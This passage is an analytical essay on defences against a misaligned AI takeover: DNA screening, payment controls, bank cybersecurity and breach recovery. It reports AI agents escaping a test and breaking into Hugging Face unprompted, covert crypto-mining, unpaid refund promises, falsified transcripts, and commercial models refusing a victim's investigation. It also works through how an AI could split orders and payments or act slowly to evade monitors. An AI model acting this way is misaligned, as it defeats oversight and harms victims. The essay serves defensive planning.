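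Many DNA sellers already screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, an executive at one such company, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor that skips the checks may win the order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking for mandatory checks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

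A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a later administration could revise it. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the duty to the whole market.

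Britain has only voluntary guidance, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). Ministers were considering legislation in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission has proposed binding duties to screen and report, which would cover some high-risk products and benchtop machines, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the act as a proposal in April, and EU ministers agreed a position on the companion directive in June, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*.

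| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Compulsory for federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027 | Voluntary guidance | Binding rules proposed |
| Cloud laboratories | General laws on dangerous organisms | General laws on dangerous organisms | General laws on dangerous organisms |
| Task platforms | General criminal law | General criminal law | General criminal law |
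| Exports | Licences for listed goods and some buyers | Licences for listed goods and some buyers | Licences for listed goods and some buyers |

The second row is the weakest part of the system. None of the three places seems to have a rule in force written specifically for cloud laboratories, so each laboratory largely decides how much to ask customers and how long to keep records. Export law is older and stricter, but it mostly applies when goods or technical knowledge cross a border, so a customer who orders from a domestic factory may never encounter it.

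Even the American rules on synthetic DNA leave other routes open. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but wanted sellers to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter organisms without starting from synthetic DNA, and that the policy does not cover machines already in use. NIST, the US standards agency, has to run much of the system, and its funding for this is uncertain.

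### Where there are few sellers

Checks are most practical in markets with few sellers. The Institute for Progress counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the EU, so a few governments could cover most of the market. It argues that 80% coverage would be enough, provided an attacker cannot tell which sellers check. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did.

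As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker picks sellers at random, and sellers that run checks stop nine out of ten bad orders.

| Share of sellers that check | Attacker's chance if the first refusal ends the attempt | Attacker's chance with five tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | over 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 98% |
| 80% | 28% | 81% |
| 100% | 10% | 41% |

An attacker does worse when 80% of sellers check orders and investigators follow up the first refusal than when every seller checks and nobody follows up. Reporting refused orders therefore matters at least as much as signing up the last sellers. Until every seller checks, an attacker who knows which ones don't succeeds every time. This is a problem for the new American policy, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and attackers could use the same information to find those that aren't.

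Deterrence also works differently on an AI than on a car thief. The risk of being switched off may deter an AI that is still inside its developer's data centre, but it only weakly deters one that has copied itself elsewhere and places orders through people who would take the blame.

National rules can also affect companies abroad. The Institute for Progress spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American market requirements to spread screening in this way without a treaty. Official lists can work faster, but they only cover companies that a government already suspects. After the Pentagon listed the Chinese contract manufacturer WuXi AppTec as a military company in June 2026, customers and suppliers cancelled contracts within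 weeks, according to The National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, though a court suspended the listing in August.

A prohibited order can get through even in a market with very few sellers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips to other companies' designs, and American export rules bar it from supplying Huawei. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei processor. It matched one TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. Although the check failed, the chip could be traced because so few factories could have made it.

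### Where there are many

Ordinary labour, machine parts and courier services have no similar bottleneck. Suppose a project needs ten orders from ten sellers. If each order looks suspicious enough that its seller stops it half the time, the chance that all ten get through is about 0.1%. If each order looks ordinary and its seller stops it only 2% of the time, the chance is 82%. This can happen without any seller being careless, because none of them can see the whole project.

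Sellers could pool their records to spot the pattern. Customers would object, since their orders reveal what they are developing, and a pool of everyone's orders would be valuable to steal. AI could make this kind of checking much cheaper. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which AI-assisted checks on DNA customers cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for checks by a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. An AI could also look for connections among thousands of routine orders that a clerk wouldn't have time to compare. But if the checker were a copy of the AI placing the orders, it could approve all of them.

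I think the pessimists are right about small jobs, but the optimists have a good case on large ones. An AI that wants a fire started or a cable cut needs only one or two people, and far too many people are willing to be hired to check them all. An AI that wants a new pathogen, advanced chips or a robot army has to go through markets where a few dozen or a few hundred companies could refuse it. Those markets help only if the companies check their customers and the AI has not, like Agent-5, already won the trust of the governments that would otherwise stop it.

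### Authorised test purchases

Governments can test how well sellers screen customers by sending buyers who should be refused. In 2007 undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, obtained a licence for radioactive material that they should not have been given, and the regulator tightened its procedures. The new American policy requires NIST to test DNA suppliers in a similar way.

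*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets a 2030 target for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Only about 200 suppliers sell gene-length sequences, so testers could try every one of them each year, using harmless orders designed to trigger a refusal. They should publish the overall result but not the names of suppliers that failed, and record how many refusals reached the authorities and how quickly.

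Cloud laboratories and contract manufacturers need the same tests. An authorised AI agent could place the orders without human help, which would also show how far an AI customer can get today. In the hardest test, testers would divide a harmless mock project among dozens of sellers and task workers and check whether anyone connected the pieces. If most sellers refused the obvious orders and pooled records exposed the divided ones, hiring outsiders would be a much less dependable route to takeover. If nobody noticed the divided project even after sellers had started sharing records, defenders would have to protect the targets directly, because they could not count on stopping the people sent to attack them.

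## Getting and moving money

Couriers, laboratories and factories charge for their work, so a misaligned AI that could not get or spend money would lose most of the attack routes that depend on hiring. Banks check who their customers are, hold suspicious payments and sometimes recover money after a fraud. Optimists hope these controls will keep large sums out of an AI's reach, while pessimists reply that skilled thieves already take enormous sums and keep most of the money. Either way, the controls would do little against an AI like Agent-5 in AI 2027, which spends governments' money with their approval.

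### Earning or stealing it

AI agents have so far earned little in trials of running legal businesses. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude lost about a fifth of its starting money in a month, partly because staff talked it into discounts. A later version mostly avoided weekly losses, but journalists at the Wall Street Journal drove the one in their newsroom more than $1,000 into debt. In a simulated year of running a vending machine, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000, and one of its tactics was to promise a customer a refund and not pay it. People supplied the premises, accounts and starting money for the real shops, so the trials do not show whether an AI could set up a business alone.

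An AI can also make money from computers it does not own. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had diverted some of their processors to mining cryptocurrency without being told to, and that a firewall had alerted them to it.

Smart contracts are a more tempting target because they hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by fixed rules, usually with no bank to reverse a mistake. In December 2025, Anthropic and partner researchers tested AI agents on simulated copies of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. Together, ten models exploited 207 of them and took a simulated $550 million, though those thefts may have been in some models' training data. The agents took a simulated $4.6 million from contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Two agents also searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found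 two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so its profit would have been about $218.

Newer models are better at exploiting flaws in smart contracts. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72% of the attack tasks in a test based on past audits, compared with 32% for GPT-5. Models did worse at finding and repairing the flaws. Developers can still check their own contracts for flaws before releasing them, but many contracts already in use are hard to change.

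Human thieves carried out the largest known theft of cryptocurrency on 21 February 2025, taking about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves had altered the web page on which Bybit's managers approved transfers, so the managers signed what looked like a routine payment. Bybit required several signatures to guard against one person's mistake, but all the signers relied on the same page.

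Bank controls did better against a comparable attempt in 2016. Intruders at Bangladesh's central bank ordered 35 payments, worth $951 million, from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank made only five, worth $101 million, partly because a word in one address happened to match a name on a sanctions list. A misspelling helped save $20 million of that, and the remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos.

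AI may make such attempts much cheaper. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computing cost of a full attack at $5,000–$10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest models. If one attack in 100 succeeded, each success would have to bring in $1 million to break even at $10,000 per attack, but only $10,000 at $100 per attack. Cheaper models would probably succeed less often, but they could still make it worthwhile to attack small banks and firms that were not worth a skilled gang's time.

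### Holding it

Banks have to identify a customer before opening an account, and an AI has no identity documents. It would need a person or company to open the account for it, or convincing false documents. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), warns that fraudsters can use synthetic identities and deepfakes at scale.

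Any program can create a cryptocurrency wallet in a moment, without an identity check. Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, said crypto-assets make money easier to send across borders and harder to trace, according to the Cyprus Mail's *CBC governor warns that cyberattacks threaten global financial stability* (2026). The Bybit theft only partly supports his claim, since bitcoin and ether transactions are public. A month after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said investigators could still trace 89% of the money. After two months they could trace 69%, had lost track of 28% and had frozen only about 4%.

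Investigators can trace stolen bitcoin or ether without being able to stop it, because no company can freeze coins in a private wallet. Stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually a dollar each. The main issuers can freeze them, and a 2025 American law requires issuers to have that ability. An AI could avoid stablecoins, but few factories accept ether, so it would probably have to convert its money at an exchange that checks identities.

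Controls on ordinary money also miss a great deal. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. The estimate is old and rough, but it suggests that identity checks mostly make laundering slower and more expensive, at least when people do it.

### Spending it

The last good chance to stop stolen money is when the payment is being made. Anthropic reported that in 2026 its model Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and prevent a $1.5 million transfer attempted by a fraudster who had got into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The case shows that AI can help with fraud that does not involve breaking into the bank. But it is a single success reported by the model's developer, which did not say how many frauds the model missed or how many legitimate payments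 it held up.

An AI could split a large sum to stay below the limits that trigger checks. Moving $10 million in payments of $9,000 would take 1,112 payments. If each has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance that none does is 33%. With 100 payments of $100,000 and a 5% chance of an alarm on each, it is 0.6%. These odds matter only if the first alarm leads investigators to the other payments. If each alarm stops just one payment, the AI loses an average of about $10,000 of the $10 million when it uses the smaller payments. Banks therefore need to compare records, as six large banks in Singapore have been able to do on a shared platform since 2024.

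Payment systems built for AI agents could help either defenders or misaligned AI. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed "mandates" that specify what an agent may buy and for how much. Coinbase's x402 lets software pay for an online service in stablecoins within seconds, without opening an account with the seller.

| Control | Cryptocurrency | Systems for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
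| Identity checks | None for a private wallet, but most exchanges check | Card networks can verify approved agents; x402 does not need an account |
| Transaction limits | Only those the wallet's owner sets | A mandate can cap each purchase |
| Settlement delays | Usually seconds or minutes, then final | Seconds with stablecoins; customers can dispute card payments |
| Freezing | Possible for the main stablecoins, not for bitcoin or ether | Depends on the money used |

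Withdrawal delays can give people time to recover stolen money, even in cryptocurrency. Some of the funds stolen from Bybit were in a token that took eight hours to withdraw, and the token's operators used that time to recover about $43 million. Spending mandates signed by the owner are useful against an AI agent that overspends, but an AI that obtained the owner's signing key could sign mandates itself.

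### Finance as a target

A misaligned AI might attack banks to disrupt them as well as to steal from them. It would have a reason to delay the disruption while it was still buying equipment, because it would need working payment systems. But it could threaten to shut those systems down, or do so once it no longer needed to buy anything.

Financial authorities warned about AI-enabled disruption through much of 2026, though mostly with human attackers in mind. In August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, told G20 ministers that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI (FSB, 2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that he wanted firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". He also asked governments to support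 the safe release of models. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (May 2026) called breaches inevitable and recommended controls to stop them from spreading.

In a letter of 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) went further and gave banks until 31 October to submit action plans with named responsibilities, resources and dates. The plans had to cover faster patching, better monitoring, checks on suppliers, and the replacement or protection of old systems. The letter went to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). To free staff for the work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on computer risks by five months. The ECB can now compare the plans and follow up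 on them, but they do not show that banks have fixed anything.

### Why banks may harden first

Banks are easier to reach than the owners of the world's PHP websites, to whom no authority could send such a letter. Supervisors can inspect banks, and the 110 banks hold about four-fifths of the euro area's bank assets, so a regulator can reach most of the system by dealing with 110 boards.

Banks also bear more of their own losses than most firms do. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of certain payment scams, up to £85,000 each, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to refuse a fraudster an account, even when the victim is another bank's customer. Banks can also cancel or recall some payments, whereas a power company can't undo the damage after an attacker ruins a transformer.

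Banks' record against cyberattacks is fairly good so far. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that the ECB found malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between January 2025 and September 2026, and that most of these malicious incidents did little damage. However, the strongest AI models were available for only the last few months of that period, and mostly to defenders.

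### What may hold them back

About a fifth of the incidents in the ECB's review began at outside suppliers. Many banks use the same cloud companies and software, so one flaw could expose many of them at once. Outsourcing also has advantages. The ECB noted that large suppliers often have privileged access to the strongest AI models and know how to use them. European banks cannot count on that access. When the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, reviewed the problem in July, Anthropic had withdrawn its latest models from European institutions, citing American export controls (ESRB, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026).

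Many banks still keep accounts on software that is decades old. The ESRB points out that engineers often designed such systems without security in mind, and that the rules on testing changes slow down repairs. Replacing the software is also risky. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system in 2018, up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

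It is unclear how much AI helps attackers against these old systems. Adrian and colleagues say AI can find flaws in code written in languages that few human attackers know, but is less effective against systems built for a single customer, which gives banks in poorer countries some protection. If this protection fades as models improve, old and unusual software will lose one of its few advantages.

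Attackers have also become faster. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another. CrowdStrike's average for 2024 was 48 minutes. Payments are getting faster too. Euro-area banks must now be able to deliver instant transfers within ten seconds, which is too little time for a person to investigate, so they have to rely on software. If that software is a misaligned AI, it can decide which payments get through. British law, by contrast, lets banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they suspect fraud.

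The ESRB expects defences to improve in the long term but thinks attackers have a "decisive short to medium-term advantage". That could be too pessimistic for the largest banks, which have the staff and supervisors to respond quickly. The ESRB's view is more plausible for small banks and for cryptocurrency firms with a few dozen employees, and an AI looking for money can target any of them.

### Following marked money

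Supervisors could test the controls by trying to beat them. With the agreement of several banks, exchanges and payment companies, they could give an AI agent $1 million of marked money and instructions to pay ten suppliers, but no identity documents. The agent would try bank transfers, stablecoins and ether. The supervisors would record how much money reached the suppliers, how quickly the firms froze the rest, and how many legitimate payments the firms blocked in the same week.

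If less than 5% of the money arrived by any route, even with the strongest models, a misaligned AI would have to rely on small sums or on the trust of people with money. If banks stopped nearly everything but the ether got through, the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money would need stricter checks. The results could also be compared with real thefts. After two months, investigators had frozen about 4% of the money stolen from Bybit. The optimists' case would be much stronger if firms regularly froze more than half of a large theft within a day.

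Testing banks as targets would need less preparation, because EU law already requires the most important financial firms to undergo realistic attack exercises at least every three years. Supervisors could run these exercises every year under the same conditions, with the best available model as the attacker, and record how far it got. If each new model got less far than the last, banks' defenses would be improving faster than AI's ability to attack them.

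## Detecting attacks and recovering from them

Intruders will sometimes get into even closely supervised banks, and they will get into old web servers far more often. A society that can't close every opening might still survive if people notice attacks quickly, limit the damage and restore what they lost. Optimists think this makes up for many gaps in hardening. Pessimists answer that it works against attackers who reveal themselves, and that a patient AI may stay hidden.

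### Planning for an intruder who is already inside

Security engineers call this approach "assume breach". They plan each system as if an intruder had already passed the outer defences, and ask how far the intruder could get.

Suppose an attacker has a hospital receptionist's password. If the hospital limits permissions, her account opens the appointment diary but not payroll or patients' records. If it separates its networks, her computer can't connect to the scanners or the pharmacy, so the attacker has to break in again to reach them. Logs record each attempt, and the hospital immediately copies them to another machine so the attacker can't erase them. If the attacker still does serious damage, staff use paper charts while the systems are restored from backups.

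These measures often fail in practice. One stealthy back door stayed in victims' networks for an average of 393 days, according to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly review by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in had often been deleted before anyone looked. Ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand payment, now seek out and delete the backups. Mandiant therefore recommends keeping backups that nobody can alter and having a separate environment for rebuilding systems, one that does not depend on the main network.

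### Speed multiplied by time

A simple model treats damage as the rate at which an intruder does harm, multiplied by the time that defenders take to notice and stop it:

damage = r × (n + s)

The damage from an attack depends on how quickly the intruder does harm, how long it takes somebody to notice, and how long it then takes to remove the intruder. Separated networks and limited permissions slow the harm, good logs shorten the time to detection, and practice shortens the time to removal. Backups make the damage easier to undo.

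In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers. Detection is still much faster than in 2011, when Mandiant's median was 416 days.

For r, suppose a human intruder takes ten actions an hour for eight hours a day, or 80 a day. The AI's speed can come from a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions in four and a half days, or roughly 3,900 a day. The table assumes that defenders usually need two days to remove an intruder.

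| Time to notice | Time to stop it | Human's actions | AI agents' actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median) | 2 days | 1,280 | 62,400 |
| 122 days (espionage median) | 2 days | 9,920 | 483,600 |
| 1 hour | 2 days | about 160 | about 8,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 5 | about 240 |

Even if defenders noticed the agents within an hour, the agents could do six times as much as a human attacker who goes unnoticed for two weeks.

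The number of actions is a crude measure of harm, because many actions fail and one success can matter more than a thousand other steps. At Hugging Face, the agents went from a first foothold to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). A company that noticed such an attack 14 days after the first foothold would have done so more than 13 days after the agents gained that control.

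The table also leaves out the fact that fast intruders make more noise. If every action carried the same small risk of raising an alarm, and a human's median time to detection was 14 days, the human would take 1,120 actions by then. The AI would set off the alarm after the same number of actions, which would take it about seven hours. The large difference comes after detection, when a two-day response would allow the human 160 more actions and the AI 7,800. Against a noisy AI, then, shortening the time to stop an intruder is more urgent than shortening the time to detect one.

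Some human criminals already move too fast for a manual response. Kutscher reports that the median time between one gang entering a network and a second gang receiving access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Software could respond faster by cutting off suspicious machines without human approval, but false alarms would cause outages. If a hospital's software gave ten false alarms a month, each cutting the network for half an hour, staff would lose network access for five hours a month. An attacker could also provoke false alarms until managers turned the software off.

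Decoys reduce the number of false alarms. Rob Lee, who helped write a review of the Hugging Face attack, recommends in an article for the training organisation SANS that companies scatter fake passwords and servers through their networks. He argues that AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones and that honest staff have no reason to touch them. If one in ten of the passwords an intruder finds is fake, an intruder who tries 20 has an 88% chance of using at least one fake.

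### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards off and without direct internet access. Agents running on these models got out and, without being told to, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

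Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an AI tool for sorting security alerts had connected several signals. The company later published a timeline. According to a summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools had raised signals, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them while the attack was running. Both accounts could be true if the AI tool connected the signals late. The agents had gained most of their access over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

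Commercial AI models then refused to help investigate, because their safeguards could not distinguish the victim's questions from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and did in hours work that would usually take days. The company replaced the stolen credentials and, according to Lee, rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because staff could not tell stray test code from hidden malware. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed connected to their test.

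OpenAI took longer to notice, although the agents were its own. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June about unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Staff shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents started on a new route out the next day.

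On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. An alert on 19 July started a new internal investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. They made this connection nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the first June alert.

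Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. That seems fair, because in June OpenAI had the alert and knew its source. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, they would probably have stopped the test eleven days before the events that led to the break-in. The company also estimates that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the estimate is a weak guide to how well the monitoring would detect the next one. METR did not check how OpenAI detected or handled the attack, because that was outside its investigation.

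### Ukraine in 2015 and Maersk in 2017

Victims sometimes recover well from attacks they failed to notice. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies, after more than six months inside the companies' networks. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of the grid manually for months. A more automated grid, with fewer engineers and no practice at manual control, would probably have taken longer to recover. Governments also gave up some service to limit the damage when they took websites offline during the PHP emergency of October 2026, but switching off a grid does more harm than switching off a website.

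NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attributed to the Russian military, spread around the world from Ukrainian accounting software on 27 June 2017. It wiped computers across Maersk, the Danish company that then carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping containers. Maersk's chairman later said staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days while handling about 80% of normal volume, largely by hand. The attack cost the company up to $300 million.

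Maersk kept its directory of users and permissions on about 150 servers that copied one another, so each protected against the failure of any other. The NotPetya attack wiped nearly all of them at once. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in WIRED, the only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect the server before the attack. A company could get the same protection deliberately by always keeping one copy offline.

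Both victims also got help from outsiders whose own systems still worked. Maersk could buy new computers and fly in specialists. Suppose a country has enough specialists to rebuild 50 large companies at once, and each takes ten days. After an attack on 1,000 companies, the last 50 would wait 190 days for the work to start. A food distributor might go bankrupt before then, or people might go hungry.

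### Resilience as a policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI policy should centre on resilience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Since experts disagree deeply about AI's risks, they want governments to choose measures that help whichever side is right, such as stronger cyber defences and better incident reporting. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because this would create single points of failure. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but still want people to control AI with audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs, much the same tools as in "assume breach".

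Jamie Bernardi and colleagues share some of this outlook in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), but they are more worried about losing control. They argue that restrictions on developing AI will work less well as more people become able to build it, so society also has to reduce the harm an AI ability causes once it has spread. They divide the measures for doing this into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the harm afterwards. For an AI that runs a power grid, avoidance might mean banning it from some decisions, defence might mean giving engineers a switch it can't override, and remedy might mean keeping enough trained staff to run the grid by hand. They see these measures as a complement to controls on development, which can buy time to adapt.

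Resilience would also support the deterrence that Buterin hopes for, since an AI gains less from an attack if people can undo it.

### Three conditions for recovery

Recovery in these cases depended on people recognising the attack, the damage being reversible, and the attacker not having disabled all the responders. Pessimists doubt that any of these conditions would hold in an attack by a misaligned AI.

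Victims often recognise attacks because the attackers want them to. According to Mandiant, 44% of ransomware victims in 2025 learned of the break-in from the attackers. An AI trying to keep its access has no reason to send a ransom note, and it can space out its actions so that defenders don't connect them. Suppose a security tool warns staff when it sees three suspicious events in the 90 days its logs cover. An intruder who leaves one such event an hour triggers the warning on the third, two hours after the first. An intruder who leaves one every 60 days never triggers it. Keeping logs for a year would catch the slow intruder after four months, but only if the logs were accurate. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were small, and the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than security staff.

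Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the risk of deceptive AI by arguing that organisations will want to see reliable work in minor roles before they give an AI important ones. This would expose an incompetent system, and probably one that cheats openly, as OpenAI's agents did. But a patient deceiver would do the minor jobs well to get the important ones, though its developers might replace it before it got them.

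Some damage, such as deaths in an epidemic, can't be reversed. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but the agents had already copied four private collections of its code. If an AI had copied itself to computers abroad, rebuilding the original servers would not have removed the copies.

Attackers also target the people who respond. In 2015 the hackers flooded one Ukrainian company's call centre with phone calls, so customers could not report the failures, and wiped computers that engineers needed for repairs. Defenders who depend on AI give attackers another target. METR's investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A misaligned AI given that work could falsely report that it had done nothing wrong.

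The Hugging Face attack did not test any of this, because the agents were fast, noisy and indifferent to most of the systems they entered. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Which attacks each approach covers

| Attack | Detection and response | Backups and manual operation | Societal adaptation |
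|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, noisy break-in | Strong if people or software can act within hours | Restores systems, but not stolen secrets | Rules for warning other victims |
| Sudden destruction of computers | Often too late | Strong if a clean copy survives | Shared specialists and spare equipment |
| Quiet intruder who waits | Weak without long, trustworthy logs | Weak, since backups may contain the intruder | Independent inspections |
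| AI that gains authority by legal means | Little to detect | Useful only if people can still do the work | Limits on authority, with expiry dates |
| Engineered epidemic | Early tests help | Backups do not apply | Stored vaccines, cleaner air |

Resilience looks strongest against the attacks in the first two rows, which people have already survived. A takeover would probably use the attacks in the next two rows. Hardening software helps least against those, except by keeping a quiet intruder out.

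### Drills that would test recovery

Companies could agree to let testers run an AI intruder inside their networks without warning the security staff. In half the trials it would work as fast as it could, and in the other half it would do one suspicious thing a month for a year. Hugging Face's 13 hours would be a sensible benchmark for the fast trials. If most companies removed the fast intruder before it gained administrator control but only one in ten ever found the slow one, the results would support the pessimists' main objection. If most found both, moving slowly would give an AI much less protection from detection.

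Some trials should also test whether staff notice when a defence tool has been compromised. With the managers' consent, testers could set the AI tool that sorts security alerts to ignore one kind of activity. If staff noticed, the company could rely on AI help with more confidence; if not, it would need a second tool from another developer and people who sometimes check the raw logs.

Hospitals, ports and power companies should rehearse recovery by working for a day without their main computers and restoring them from backups while the system that manages passwords is also down. Several organizations in one region should do this on the same day, because a drill at one would not show whether there are enough specialists for all of them. If they all recovered without staff from outside the region and within the ten days Maersk took, a broad attack would look survivable.

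Real break-ins will add evidence too. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, so the 14-day median mostly describes human attackers. Mandiant's figures for 2026 could separate AI attackers from human ones. Finding an AI system that had hidden from its own developer for months would be strong evidence for the pessimists, while finding none would be only weak evidence for the optimists until companies kept logs long enough to check.
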